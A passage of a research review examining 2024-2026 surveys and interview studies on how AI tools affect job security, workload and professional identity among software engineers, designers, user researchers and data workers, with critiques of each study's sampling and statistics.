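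If the same people answered both statements, at least 16% of them, or about 33 people, both rejected the idea that their role would be replaced and expected the market to shrink, because 62% and 54% add up to 116%. The overlap could be as high as 54%. The two views are compatible. Suppose a company employs 100 engineers, ten leave each year to retire or work elsewhere, and the company replaces only five of them. After five years it has 75 engineers and has dismissed nobody. An engineer who stayed throughout was right to feel safe and to expect a smaller field. The shrinkage hurts people who never got in, such as graduates, and people who left and now want to come back.

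The two beliefs also fit together if AI redefines the role, since companies may then keep engineers but need fewer of them. A third reason is that an engineer knows in detail why her employer depends on her but knows the rest of the field mostly from the news. This could also explain why Anthropic's respondents in June 2026 thought other people were more likely than themselves to lose a job. The 62% of people who feel safe could all keep their jobs only if the field lost no more than 38% of its jobs, and even then the people who feel safe may not be the ones who stay.

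A shrinking field hurts even engineers whose jobs are safe. An engineer with fewer outside offers has less leverage when she asks for a raise, and would have a harder time finding another job if she were laid off. She might say in Stack Overflow's survey that AI is no threat to her current job and still be pessimistic about her career.

Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), an online survey of developers that collected 5,463 responses between July and September 2026, asked how likely people thought it was that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Half thought it unlikely, 24% as likely as not, 18% somewhat likely and 8% very likely. The question did not mention AI, so answers could also reflect other causes, such as poor health or an employer's bankruptcy. This broader scope may explain why a smaller share thought a forced career change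 unlikely than rejected replacement by AI in the study by Giray and colleagues.

A quarter of these respondents had been laid off at some point, and nearly one in ten had been laid off in the previous nine months. At that recent rate, a quarter of developers would be laid off within about two years if nobody were laid off twice. Most respondents have presumably worked for longer than that, so either layoffs have recently run well above their usual rate or people who had just lost a job were more likely to answer. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, only 2% had moved to a new role involuntarily in the past year, but that figure leaves out anyone still looking for a new role.

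Devographics also reports that about two-thirds of respondents had recently lost motivation for work. The list of symptoms had no "none" option, and 979 people gave no answer. If none of them had symptoms to report, the share would drop to 54%, still a majority, so two-thirds is best treated as the upper end.

In the Devographics survey, 49% of developers felt positive about AI and 42% negative, a much more even split than Stack Overflow's 62% favourable and 22% unfavourable. Stack Overflow asked about AI tools in people's own work, whereas Devographics asked for an overall opinion of AI. A developer can find an agent useful every day and still dislike AI's effects on the climate, artists or the hiring of juniors. Devographics describes these views as heavily polarised, and its chart does show two camps with a dip between them, but fewer than one in ten respondents chose either extreme.

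### Pressure to be seen using AI

In October 2026 Adaptavist, a software consultancy, published a survey of 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 37% worried they could lose their job if they did not use AI. It also reports that 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 58% said AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance.

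An engineer with this worry fears how her manager will react to her habits. She may expect to lose her job over AI even if she believes it writes bad code and could never replace her. This would not be displacement, since AI would not be doing her work, and it is unclear how she would answer a question about whether AI threatens her job.

The most quoted result is that 52% "use AI more often than necessary to meet organisational expectations". Sugue takes this to mean that half of developers use AI mainly to show management that they are adopting it. The result doesn't show this, because the 52% would include a developer who asks an agent for help twenty times a day because it is useful and twice more to raise her reported usage. The phrase could also mean either that people use AI more than their work requires in order to please their employer, or that they use it more than their employer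 expects because they like it. The rest of the article supports the first meaning, but some respondents may have read it differently.

In the same survey, 54% of respondents said that their employer's expectations about AI had made them more anxious about their long-term career prospects. The share was 61% among those who felt that their employer was forcing AI on them. The gap between this group and the other respondents is wider than seven points, because the 54% includes both. If half of the sample felt forced, the figure for the rest would be 47%. The pressure did not necessarily cause the anxiety, since a developer who already fears for her career is more likely to experience a manager's suggestion as an order.

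Sugue reports that 60% of respondents said their employers were asking them to do more with fewer resources because of AI, 41% would remove AI agents from the workforce if they could, and 43% thought software development was becoming a less attractive career. Woollacott (2026), in *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*, reports that three in ten said AI was already harming their career progression. Their reasons included fewer chances to learn by doing and a "verification tax", the time spent checking what AI has written. Adaptavist advises companies on software and used the results to argue that they should stop counting AI use, so it had a reason to ask about the harm that counting does. The survey is more useful for identifying kinds of pressure than for exact percentages.

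Evidence from companies points the same way. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reports that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard that ranked staff by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure usage. Uber used up its AI budget in four months. Both companies learned that using more tokens did not bring more output. An engineer can move up such a leaderboard without producing more, for example by having an agent rewrite the same file five times.

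Many engineers doubted the way their employers measured them before these schemes became common. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) found that 66% of developers did not believe, or were not sure, that current metrics reflected their real contribution. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025 and weighted the answers by country, employment, programming language and use of its own products. Weighting reduces the influence of groups that are too large in the sample, but it cannot correct for traits that JetBrains has no figures on, such as how strongly someone feels about metrics. The company warns that its users may still have been more likely to respond.

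Adoption figures also include some AI use meant to satisfy managers. In 2026, 73% of Stack Overflow respondents who used coding assistants or agents did so daily, and a third of daily AI users spent four or more hours a day with AI. Some of those hours may be for show, but not all of them can be, because developers also strongly wanted AI when no employer was watching. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat an experiment that timed developers with and without AI, and had to give up because developers refused to work without it, even on a limited number of tasks.

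Counting how much engineers use AI also misses differences in skill. The Pixel Pioneers blog post *AI’s impact on software engineers in 2026* (2026) appears to reprint part of a survey write-up from the newsletter the Pragmatic Engineer. It quotes a principal engineer at a large US company who believed that their use of AI was more sophisticated than that of most colleagues and worried about "a disconnect between my work and theirs". Another respondent thought that finding a way of working that suits one's own habits mattered more than finding the best method overall. A leaderboard would score these engineers on volume alone, and might rank them below a colleague who lets an agent run all day.

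### Do the surveys agree on a trend?

Most of the changes over time point towards more worry, but each has another possible explanation. For example, the share of Stack Overflow respondents who said they were unhappy at work rose between 2025 and 2026, but their number fell from about 7,560 to 6,161. The share rose because the number of other respondents fell faster, from about 19,060 to 12,715. This could have happened without any change in mood if contented developers stopped visiting the site sooner than unhappy ones.

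The surveys differ on whether burnout is rising. In the newsletter survey, the share of technology workers with significant burnout rose by 11 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. In each of those years, 62% of the developers surveyed by Devographics reported burnout. Devographics asks whether people have ever had burnout in their careers, so someone who burned out in 2015 is counted every year, and the figure would hardly change even if 2026 were much worse than 2025. The newsletter's question about present feelings is better at detecting a recent change, though engineers are only part of its sample.

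In 2024, Stack Overflow asked which of six ethical issues in AI mattered most. Job replacement came last, chosen by 34% of respondents, while 79% chose misinformation. CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement* (2026) reports that web developers ranked job displacement first among AI risks, ahead of military use, security and cost. Fear of job loss may well have grown, but these rankings don't establish that, because the 2024 question was about ethical responsibilities. Someone who ranks misinformation first among ethical issues can still see losing their job as the greater personal risk.

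The surveys show a modest rise in fear about jobs between 2024 and 2025, which a change in who answered the question might explain, and they have no comparable figure for 2026. Stack Overflow publishes each person's answers anonymously, and Our World in Data has already used them to recalculate AI adoption among professional developers. The same method could show whether AI users were more worried about their jobs in 2025 than in 2024. It couldn't make the 2025 and 2026 answers on trust comparable, because nobody can work out how people who answered the 2026 version of the question would have answered the 2025 one.

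## Surveys of designers, user researchers and data workers

Stack Overflow has asked tens of thousands of engineers whether AI threatens their jobs. Surveys of designers and user researchers are much smaller, and most of the organisers sell tools to the respondents or invest in companies that do. The organisers ask much more about tools and working habits than about job loss. There is even less evidence on data workers, although they were the most likely to fear losing a job to AI in Segal and Rachitsky's newsletter survey.

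### Designers who ship code

Designers used to hand mock-ups to engineers, who wrote the code, but many now write some of the code themselves with AI. For *AI in Design 2026* (2026), the venture capital firms Designer Fund and Foundation Capital surveyed more than 900 designers in over 60 countries and held more than 25 in-depth interviews. Half of the designers surveyed had shipped AI-generated code in a live product, and 91% used AI for design tasks every week, up from 54% in the firms' 2025 survey.

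The 50% includes every respondent who has shipped AI-generated code at least once, so a designer who corrected the colour of one button counts the same as one who writes code every day. It also includes design engineers, whose job combines design and coding and who make up 20% of respondents, according to Foundation Capital's *How AI is reshaping design in tech* (2026). If all the design engineers have shipped AI-generated code, about 38% of the other respondents have too. The share at early-stage start-ups is higher but uncertain, because the report gives 66% in its text and 84% in a chart.

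UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026) gives a better idea of how much coding designers do. UX Tools, which publishes a newsletter for designers, collected 1,478 responses from designers and other builders between 14 March and 6 April 2026. It asked how much of their building time went on "vibe coding" (using AI to generate working code they may not fully understand). About 38% did none, 18% did it occasionally, 13% spent about half their time on it and 31% spent most or nearly all of it. UX Tools says that 43.8% of designers spend more than half their building time this way, but that total includes people who answered "about half", so 31% is the safer figure for heavy users.

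Few of these people trust AI output enough to release it unchanged. In the same survey, 34% treated it as a first draft to edit heavily, 29% used it only to explore ideas, 25% would ship it after a review, and fewer than 10% would ship it with minor changes or none. In the Designer Fund survey, 62% named unreliable output as their biggest challenge. Both questions covered AI output in general, including images and layouts as well as code. "Review" could therefore mean different things to different respondents, since a designer can check a layout by eye but may not be able to tell whether the code behind it exposes customers' data.

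Figma, which sells the design software that 83% of UX Tools' respondents use every week, runs its own yearly survey about AI. Two of its researchers said on the podcast AI and Design that 61% of designers in the 2026 survey used AI to build fully functional prototypes, up from roughly 10% a year earlier. A prototype is a working model for colleagues to try out that customers may never see, so this result is weaker evidence that designers are doing engineers' work than the figures for shipped code are.

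Figma also interviewed 630 people about how AI had changed teamwork. They described small changes. Designers who notice a visual fault now fix it themselves instead of filing a request with an engineer, and engineers make pieces that are missing from a design. One of the podcast's hosts had heard from many engineers who were glad to be rid of such fixes. According to Figma's researchers, talk of merging roles makes many people anxious because they imagine larger changes, with designers releasing whole features and engineers generating whole interfaces.

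In Designer Fund's survey, 65% of designers said they were taking on more product or engineering work, and 40% said that product managers and engineers were doing more design work. Small fixes could account for much of this expansion. Designers answered both questions and know their own new duties better than their colleagues', so the two percentages are not a fair measure of which group is taking on more of the other's work.

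*The UX Designer's Nightmare* (Webster, 2026) is more pessimistic about the same change. Webster, a designer, writes that job advertisements on LinkedIn increasingly demand AI-assisted development and "production-ready" prototypes, so that one person has to supply both the look of a product and its code. This is Webster's impression, not a count of the advertisements. The Foundation Capital figures support part of it, as 43% of designers say their companies expect working prototypes and 36% say projects now start with a prototype instead of a written brief. Neither figure measures how many employers expect finished code.

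### What designers expect for their own jobs

UX Tools asked how AI would affect people's roles over the next two years, and the answers varied widely by role:

| Role | About half or more of building time on AI-generated code | Expects to be more valuable | Expects little change | Expects to be less secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design engineer | 80.9% | 50.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Lead or principal designer | 56.8% | 43.2% | 24.6% | 20.0% |
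| Manager or director | 46.6% | 35.4% | 22.4% | 23.6% |
| Non-designer | 50.9% | 31.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Individual contributor (a specialist who manages nobody) | 35.0% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Researcher | 26.1% | 17.4% | 21.7% | 39.1% |

The bottom row covers only 23 people. Nine expected to be less secure and four expected to be more valuable. UX Tools warns that this group is too small to give more than a direction, yet it headlines the result "Researchers Feel Most at Risk". The row for individual contributors is more reliable and shows more designers expecting to lose security than to gain value. The question doesn't distinguish losing a job from having it change, so a designer who is sure of keeping her job but expects to stop drawing could reasonably have answered "less secure".

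The groups that use AI most for coding are also the most confident. Coding may make a designer harder to replace, but the confidence may also come from their roles, since design engineers could already code before AI, and leads and managers have more experience and more say over their work. UX Tools also found that workflow satisfaction was 5.9 out of 10 among people who did no vibe coding and 7.4 among those who did nearly all their building that way, though it cautions that people who take up new tools quickly may be more satisfied by temperament. Its published raw data could be used to check whether individual contributors who code with AI feel more secure than those who don't, which would remove the effect of role but not of temperament.

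Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) found a similar pattern among creative workers in general, including photographers. Adobe classed a quarter of them as "AI Champions", and 55% of this group were very optimistic about their careers. Among its "Deliberate Skeptics", 35% were pessimistic. Adobe, which sells design software with AI features, grouped people by their attitude to AI, so some link with optimism was almost bound to appear. Like the newsletter survey's result on feeling "amplified", this finding can't show which attitude came first.

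Employers' hiring preferences also affect job security. Half the design leaders in the Designer Fund survey said they put more emphasis on AI fluency when hiring. If leaders replace designers with people who know the tools better, designers can lose their jobs even when the team stays the same size.

The surveys give clearer evidence of rising workloads than of job loss. In the Designer Fund survey, 73% of designers felt rising expectations about output, quality and speed. Only 28% of leaders said their companies had formally updated how they evaluate, pay or hire people, and 4% had changed their pay structure. Similarly, 61% of designers in the newsletter survey expected more work for the same pay. Companies can raise salaries without changing their pay structure, so the share that gave designers raises may be higher than 4%. Higher expectations may be about quality and don't necessarily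 mean longer hours.

The share of designers who said that AI had reduced collaboration rose from 5% to 20% in a year, and several told Designer Fund that they spent more time writing prompts and less time talking to teammates. Many people value collaboration in a job, so this decline counts as qualitative job insecurity if designers expect it to continue.

AI has taken over early drafts first. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports that AI makes first-pass work much easier and that people spend the time saved on judgment. When Designer Fund and Foundation Capital asked designers where they relied on their own judgment over AI, 81% named final visual polish, 79% creative direction and 71% understanding what users need. Many of the small code fixes that Figma's interviewees described are visual polish, so learning to code with AI means those designers do more of the task they most want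 to keep.

### User researchers and layoffs

User Interviews, a company that recruits participants for studies, surveys user researchers every year and reached 485 people in 2025. *Navigating the Turbulence*, UserTesting's summary of the survey, reports that 21% of them knew of layoffs among researchers at their organisation, 26% among designers and 24% among engineers. UserTesting, which sells research tools, concludes that layoffs did not affect researchers disproportionately.

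The figures don't support that conclusion, because companies employ far more engineers than researchers. Suppose a company has 200 engineers and five researchers, and each has a 2% chance of losing their job. The company has about a 98% chance of laying off at least one engineer, but only about a 10% chance of laying off a researcher. If each person faced the same risk, respondents would report layoffs among engineers much more often than among researchers. They reported them only slightly more often, which suggests that an individual researcher was more likely to be laid off than an individual engineer. Part of the difference may arise because respondents notice when a close colleague leaves more readily than when an engineer on another floor does.

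AI probably wasn't the main cause of layoffs among researchers. The share of respondents reporting that their company had laid off researchers stayed nearly flat, at about a fifth in 2023, 22% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, while the share of researchers using AI in their work rose from 20% to 56% and then to 80%. If researchers' use of AI were driving the layoffs, layoffs should have become more common. But AI could have replaced an earlier cause, such as high interest rates, without changing the total, and the surveys did not establish why companies made the cuts.

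User Interviews' *The State of User Research* (2024), a survey of 759 people, found that 23% felt negative about the future of the industry, up from 14% in 2023. UserTesting puts the share with "bad vibes" about the future of user research at 49% in 2025, though the size of that increase may partly reflect a different way of asking the question or grouping the answers. In the 2024 survey, 73% said they could easily see research remaining a core part of their role in ten years, even though most specialists were pessimistic about job opportunities in the field. Engineers in the study by Giray and colleagues similarly felt safe in their role but expected fewer jobs.

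Layoffs also change the work of the researchers who stay. In User Interviews' *The State of Research Strategy* (2025), people at organisations that had laid off staff were more likely than people at other organisations to track how research influenced decisions (71% against 51%) and how efficient it was (49% against 28%). Only 40% of those at organisations with layoffs thought their leaders valued research, against 58% of all respondents. Leaders who doubted the value of research may have been more willing to cut researchers, or researchers may have lost faith in their leaders after the cuts.

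The Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, also reviews the profession each year. Human2AI's *Nielsen Norman Group* (2026), a summary of the January 2026 review, reports that the job market for designers and user researchers began to stabilise in late 2024, and that senior and generalist positions have come back faster than entry-level ones. The review reflects the judgment of the consultancy's experts.

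### Studies by people who are not researchers

Product managers, designers and marketers increasingly run their own user studies, a practice researchers call democratisation. In the 2025 User Interviews survey, 71% of respondents said that people without a research title did research at their organisation. In 2024, a typical team had up to five such people for every dedicated researcher, compared with two in 2021 and 2022.

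User Interviews argues that non-researchers who run studies, such as product managers, don't replace researchers and may even create demand for them, because organisations with more of these colleagues were also more likely to employ dedicated researchers. Company size is a simpler explanation, since large companies have more of every kind of employee. Of the respondents whose organisations had 100 or more such colleagues, 98% worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 95% of respondents from companies of that size had at least one dedicated researcher. To support its argument, User Interviews would need evidence that companies of the same size hire more researchers after their product managers start running studies.

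Researchers also spend time helping these colleagues, for example by checking their questions before a study. At organisations with 6 to 19 of these colleagues, 36% of respondents spent 10% to 24% of their time on this support, which User Interviews calls a "democratization tax". The upper figure is more than one day of a five-day week. A researcher who hands over some studies but still has as many projects as before therefore has a heavier workload.

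Maze, which sells software that lets people in any role run studies, surveyed nearly 500 people between 23 December 2025 and 13 January 2026. Maze's *AI becomes baseline, judgment becomes the edge* (2026) describes the method and main results, and its *The Future of User Research Report 2026* (2026) gives more of the percentages. Only 44% of respondents were researchers, and another 26% were designers. Of all respondents, 39% said product managers ran studies at their organisation, 23% said marketers did, and 13% said their organisation gave these colleagues no support.

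Maze also reports that 66% of respondents had seen demand for research increase, up from 55% a year earlier. It mistakenly advertises this result as "Research demand is up 20%". The 20% is the growth in the share of respondents who noticed an increase, and the survey did not measure how much demand itself rose. The result is still a sign that researchers' work is intensifying, at least where the number of researchers has stayed the same.

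Maze says flatly that AI is not replacing user researchers. It cites a survey question that asked researchers and their colleagues where human judgment remains essential, for which 82% chose interpreting nuance and emotion, 80% ethical decisions and 76% framing the right questions. A company could agree that people should keep these tasks and still dismiss its researcher if its managers decided that a product manager's judgment was good enough.

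AI took over transcription and summaries first. Colleagues took over small usability tests, in which a few people try out a design. One specialist in research operations (the staff who recruit participants and manage tools) told User Interviews in 2024 that most of the researchers they had worked with wanted to move from this smaller-scale work to more strategic projects. Researchers who make that move depend on employers wanting enough strategic projects. In Maze's survey, 35% of respondents thought the researcher's role was becoming more strategic, and 33% thought it was becoming more blended with other kinds of research.

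User Interviews' *The State of Research Operations* (2025) draws on interviews with 21 research operations staff, who said AI was expanding their responsibilities. Nine found the work interesting or exciting at the time, and ten were struggling with demands for faster and larger-scale research. The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

### Synthetic participants

Some companies now offer synthetic participants, also called synthetic users, which are AI-generated profiles that stand in for the people researchers study. The researcher describes a type of person, such as a nurse in her thirties who works nights, and may add data about real customers. The model then answers interview questions in that role within minutes, and no participant has to be paid.

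Using AI as the interviewer is a different method, because the answers still come from real people. Figma interviewed its 630 participants this way. The AI interviewer replaced the open text boxes in Figma's earlier questionnaires, so it took no interviews away from the company's researchers. At half an hour each, 630 interviews would take one person about eight weeks of full-time work, which few teams would have paid for. But a company that gives AI the 20 interviews its staff used to run has removed part of a researcher's job.

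Researchers have mostly rejected synthetic participants so far. In User Interviews' *The State of Synthetic Users*, 44% of respondents had at least some familiarity with them. Development Corporate, a consultancy that summarised the report, says that only five of the 150 respondents were enthusiastic, 24% were cautiously optimistic and 9% were neutral, and that 63% of organisations had no position on the subject. The most widely accepted use, which only 47% accepted, was help with designing surveys and screeners, the short questionnaires that select participants. This use carries little risk because synthetic participants can expose confusing questions in a draft while real people still supply the findings.

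Many researchers nevertheless expect synthetic participants to spread. In a survey by Lyssna, another seller of research tools, 48% of researchers picked synthetic users and AI participants as a trend that would affect their field in 2026. That ranked second, behind AI-assisted analysis (88%) and ahead of studies by non-researchers (36%). Researchers who distrust the method may still name it as a trend because they expect managers to like the price.

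The Nielsen Norman Group compared synthetic users with the results of three real studies and judged the synthetic users' answers "too shallow to be useful". According to ZURB, a design company, the synthetic users said they had finished every course they took, while a real person would report finishing three out of seven and explain why, for example because of a change of job. Participants who never give up can't help a company that runs online courses learn why people do, which is what it most needs to know. The test covered only three studies, and a model supplied with a company's own customer records might do better.

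Managers' opinions of synthetic participants may affect researchers' job security more than the accuracy of the method does. A poor synthetic study still produces a fluent report, and a manager who has never read a good interview transcript has little to compare it with. None of these surveys shows how many companies have cut research jobs because of synthetic participants.

### Data workers

Natural-language querying affects data analysts much as democratisation affects user researchers. Most managers can't write the database queries needed to answer business questions, so they used to have to ask an analyst and wait. Now a product manager at a bank can type "How many customers did we lose in March?" and an AI tool writes the query, runs it and returns a number.

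Suppose 400 customers closed their accounts in March and another 2,600 had made no payment for three months. Asked how many customers the company lost, the tool could reasonably answer 400 or 3,000, depending on the definition of "lost", and either query would run without an error. Two teams that word the question differently may therefore get different numbers. Somebody then has to decide what counts as a lost customer, write the definition down and make sure the tool uses it. Colleagues are therefore most likely to take over routine queries and charts first, while analysts and analytics engineers have the best case for keeping the work of defining and checking the figures.

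People in other disciplines have begun to work with data themselves. Designer Fund reports that AI has brought designers into areas most of them hadn't worked in before, such as using business data at scale to influence decisions. Stack Overflow found in 2025 that some engineers use AI agents for data work. Both groups probably include people who would once have asked an analyst, although some of the work is new and would never have gone to one.

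The best-known yearly surveys of data workers also come from companies that sell to them. dbt Labs, whose software turns raw records into clean tables, publishes *State of Analytics Engineering*, and Anaconda, which distributes data science software, publishes *State of Data Science*. Surveys of data workers are poorly suited to measuring bypassing, because analysts can say how often they use AI to write queries but don't see the questions that colleagues no longer bring to them. An analyst whose requests fall from 40 a week to 25 can't tell whether colleagues took the other 15 questions to an AI tool or didn't ask them at all.

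User Interviews partly avoids this problem by asking researchers how many of their colleagues run studies and how much time they spend helping those colleagues. Asking analysts the same two questions would show whether natural-language querying has reduced their work or, as with some user researchers, replaced part of it with checking what colleagues have done.

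## Interviews, focus groups and written answers

Researchers were the group most likely to expect less job security in the UX Tools survey, but the survey had no question about their reasons. An interviewer could ask whether a researcher fears a layoff, for example, or expects product managers to take over her studies.

In a typical interview study, researchers talk to about 20 people for up to an hour each, working from prepared questions and following up on the answers. They label passages of the transcripts with short codes, such as "misses programming", and group the codes into themes. They usually stop interviewing when further interviews add no new themes, a point they call saturation. By then they have probably heard most of the themes that similar people would raise, but they don't know how common each one is. If 12 of 20 volunteers mention a fear, the share among all engineers could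 be far lower.

Counts of interview remarks also mean something different from survey percentages. Survey respondents all get the same question, but an interviewee who fears layoffs may not think to mention them. If the interviewer raises the subject, nearly everyone will have something to say about it.

Interview studies can take years to publish, so a recent paper may report old opinions. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses focus groups from October and November 2023. *AI in the Workplace* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) uses interviews from January to April 2024. A participant who said then that AI could not do her job was judging much weaker tools than the agents of 2026.

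### Craft and ownership

Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, give the most detailed account of how engineers experience working with agents. They interviewed 21 staff at a Danish company about a year after it introduced AI tools, for an average of 50 minutes each. The company has 1,200 employees and makes software for public health, government and taxation. Alami coded the transcripts one by one without a fixed list of codes, and Paja reviewed the coding. Twelve participants then commented on a 15-page report of the results, and none of their comments changed the conclusions.

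The company did not force staff to use AI, but it rated them on a five-level "maturity model" that ranged from novice to running agents. Its AI programme director forwarded the study invitation, knew who had volunteered and took part herself, which may have made some participants more guarded.

The engineers mostly described losing the work itself. One had always thought that producing code was the real job, and now saw himself as "a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code". Another said the final product no longer felt like something he had made. A third had worked hard at navigating a codebase quickly and felt that this skill no longer mattered. None refused to use AI, and the first two were among the three participants who had gone furthest with agents. These engineers expected to keep working in the profession, so their complaint is a case of qualitative job insecurity.

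Alami and colleagues sorted such remarks into five "psychological costs" and counted how many people in each role mentioned each one:

| Cost | Engineers (10) | Testers (3) | Architects (3) | Senior managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has taken over the work that defined them professionally | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The work has become less meaningful or satisfying | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anxiety about answering for what AI produces | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
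| Distress about where AI is heading | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavier mental load | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An engineer who mentioned a drawback once counts the same as one who returned to it throughout the interview. The questions also explain part of the engineers' near-perfect scores. The interviewer asked how participants felt about the change to their role and could follow up by asking how they felt about being responsible for code they had not written, which is likely to lead an engineer to admit some unease.

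The differences between roles are more informative, though Alami and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for statistical comparison. They argue that what people lose depends less on how much they use AI than on whether it takes over the activity through which they exercise their skill. For engineers that activity is writing code, and for testers it is finding faults. One test engineer enjoyed using AI to spot gaps in her tests. But the zero for testers in the first row depends on what the researchers counted. Elsewhere they describe the testers' professional identity as disrupted "in a different form", because the standing of their role had become uncertain.

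One architect complained that AI was removing the fun parts of his job and called himself a "prompt monkey". He was also pleased that it gave him "a developer in my back pocket" to build his prototypes.

Experience could explain some of what the engineers felt, since 19 of the 21 participants had worked in software for at least ten years and had formed their idea of the job long before generative AI. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) cites 11 interviews at another company in which seniority affected how engineers adjusted their professional identity, and argues that role probably matters too. The Danish results fit that argument, but ten engineers are too few to separate the effects of seniority and role.

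Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied mostly people in other roles and concluded that participants tied ownership to deciding what to make rather than to writing the code. For *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, they interviewed 22 people who had used AI coding tools: nine designers, four software engineers, three user researchers, two product managers and four founders or designer-developers. The interviews took place in May and June 2025, and five researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the results into themes. A designer who describes a screen and receives a working page can still feel that it is hers because, unlike the Danish engineers who felt a loss of ownership, she had never written the code herself.

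The same interviews suggest that this kind of ownership can be fragile. Participants said that relying too heavily on AI eroded their skills, and that working with AI taught them about code only if they could already program. A designer may therefore own the idea behind a feature but be unable to explain why it fails. Her wider role then depends on an engineer checking the result.

Some of this tension predates agents. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (Law and Varanasi, 2025) reviewed 23 mostly qualitative studies from 2022 to 2024, covering 18 occupations. It found that professionals who handed routine tasks to AI took on the new work of supervising the tool and correcting its output, which it calls "AI managerial labor." This work pulled them away from what they saw as their profession. Agents have since taken over more of the production, which leaves more to supervise.

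One of the Danish engineers writes code by hand every morning to avoid losing the skill. When asked how he dealt with the extra mental strain, he said he didn't deal with it and just kept going. Others now define their job as delivering working software or guarding the overall design.

### What 121 written answers count

Written answers can reach more people than interviews, but they don't allow follow-up questions. In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. Technostress is the strain of using new technology and adapting to it. The researchers recruited 102 participants through Prolific, an online recruitment platform, 16 at a large South American software company and three through their own contacts. Most were software engineers, and nine were data scientists or machine learning engineers.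 Two researchers coded the answers separately, compared their codes and settled disagreements before forming themes.

One question asked how, if at all, the growth of AI had created "concerns, uncertainty, or pressure" about the respondent's future career. The answers produced seven themes:

| Theme | People | Share of 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecurity about whether software careers remain viable | 55 | 45% |
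| Changed roles and responsibilities | 36 | 30% |
| Pressure to keep adapting | 31 | 26% |
| AI as an opportunity, not a threat | 29 | 24% |
| New pressure from employers | 25 | 21% |
| Uncertainty about the value of expertise | 24 | 20% |
| Harder entry and progression | 21 | 17% |

Each figure is the number of people whose answer included the theme. The figures add up to 221, or nearly two themes per answer, so adding the first two rows would count some people twice. The theme that 55 people mentioned combines layoffs, falling demand for developers and difficulty finding the next job, so these people don't necessarily all expect to lose their jobs. Some may feel safe where they are but dread having to apply elsewhere. Giray and colleagues asked separately about people's own roles and the job market, and far more people were pessimistic about the market than about their own roles.

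Asking about concerns invites people to name some, which raises the counts. The open text box lowers them, because a respondent who writes about changing duties may also fear a layoff and not mention it. Because the question asked for concerns, it is more notable that 29 people, a quarter of the respondents, reported none or described AI as an opportunity.

Only 22 of the 121 wrote about losing ownership or control of their work, in reply to another question about how AI had changed their technical work. All ten Danish engineers expressed a loss of professional identity. The difference in method explains much of that gap, since the Danish engineers were interviewed for 50 minutes and asked how the change felt. Experience may explain some of the rest, because people who learned to program with AI have less of the earlier way of working to miss. The Danish participants had a median of 20 years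 in the industry, while 75 of the 121 had five years or fewer.

More people wrote about the difficulty of the work. When asked about stressful experiences, 63 said AI had made software harder to understand, control or maintain, and 59 described extra work, such as reviewing code that looked correct but contained hidden faults. One respondent's managers assumed that everything now went faster, so they set more work with shorter deadlines. Another had taken over data science work after layoffs that the respondent blamed on AI. That case involved displacement for the data scientists, and task expansion and probably intensification for the respondent who stayed.

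### Who fears replacement

In 2024, technical staff at Argonne National Laboratory, a US research centre with several thousand employees, mostly felt that their jobs were safe. Most scientists and technical specialists saw AI as another tool. For *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025) collected 66 usable survey answers and interviewed 22 of the respondents for half an hour each between April and July. They counted how many written answers raised each topic and used the interviews to understand the reasons.

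Only 5% of survey respondents, about three people, brought up jobs. That is a poor measure of how many were worried about them, because the survey asked about ethical concerns in general and did not mention employment. The volunteers also tended to be early adopters, who may have been more comfortable with AI than their colleagues. The laboratory's own chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already dated at the time of the interviews.

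The exceptions at Argonne had different reasons. An IT worker who maintained existing systems expected AI to put people out of work, especially older colleagues who did not want to learn new technology. A safety specialist there with no formal training in software had used AI to build a working program for checking instruments in a couple of days. A data scientist also thought AI could do much of his job, given enough time, but the idea delighted him and he was building the automated workflow himself.

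A science communicator at the laboratory felt devalued. She wrote in her survey answer that a recent AI-generated publication had used her ideas without credit, and that researchers did not understand how much effort science writing takes. She was complaining about her colleagues' opinion of her work as much as the quality of the AI's writing. Her skill does little to protect her job if the people who commission articles cannot tell a good one from an adequate one.

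Díaz and colleagues found that communications workers worried most about replacement. The study held seven two-hour online focus groups with 30 US technology workers in six job functions: machine learning engineering, product policy, user experience research and design, product management, technical writing, and communications. A recruiting firm found the participants. The discussions were about the humanlike qualities of AI, so remarks about jobs were incidental. Two researchers coded each transcript with a shared codebook that combined categories from earlier literature with new ones.

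Only three of the 30 participants worked mainly in communications or public relations, and Díaz and colleagues say they did not design the groups for systematic comparison. Their examples of this fear are mostly about other concerns. One participant worried that students would never learn to be creative, and another that writing on the internet would become uniform. In these remarks, neither mentions expecting to lose her own job. The finding agrees with the communicator's experience at Argonne, but it is based on very few people.

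The focus groups offer better evidence of how other people's use of AI changes a job. A policy analyst whose work included checking identity documents left her employer because convincing AI-generated forgeries arrived faster than she could deal with them. A user researcher had to prove to interviewees that she was a person before they would speak openly to her. Counting how often these two workers used AI themselves would not show why their work had become harder.

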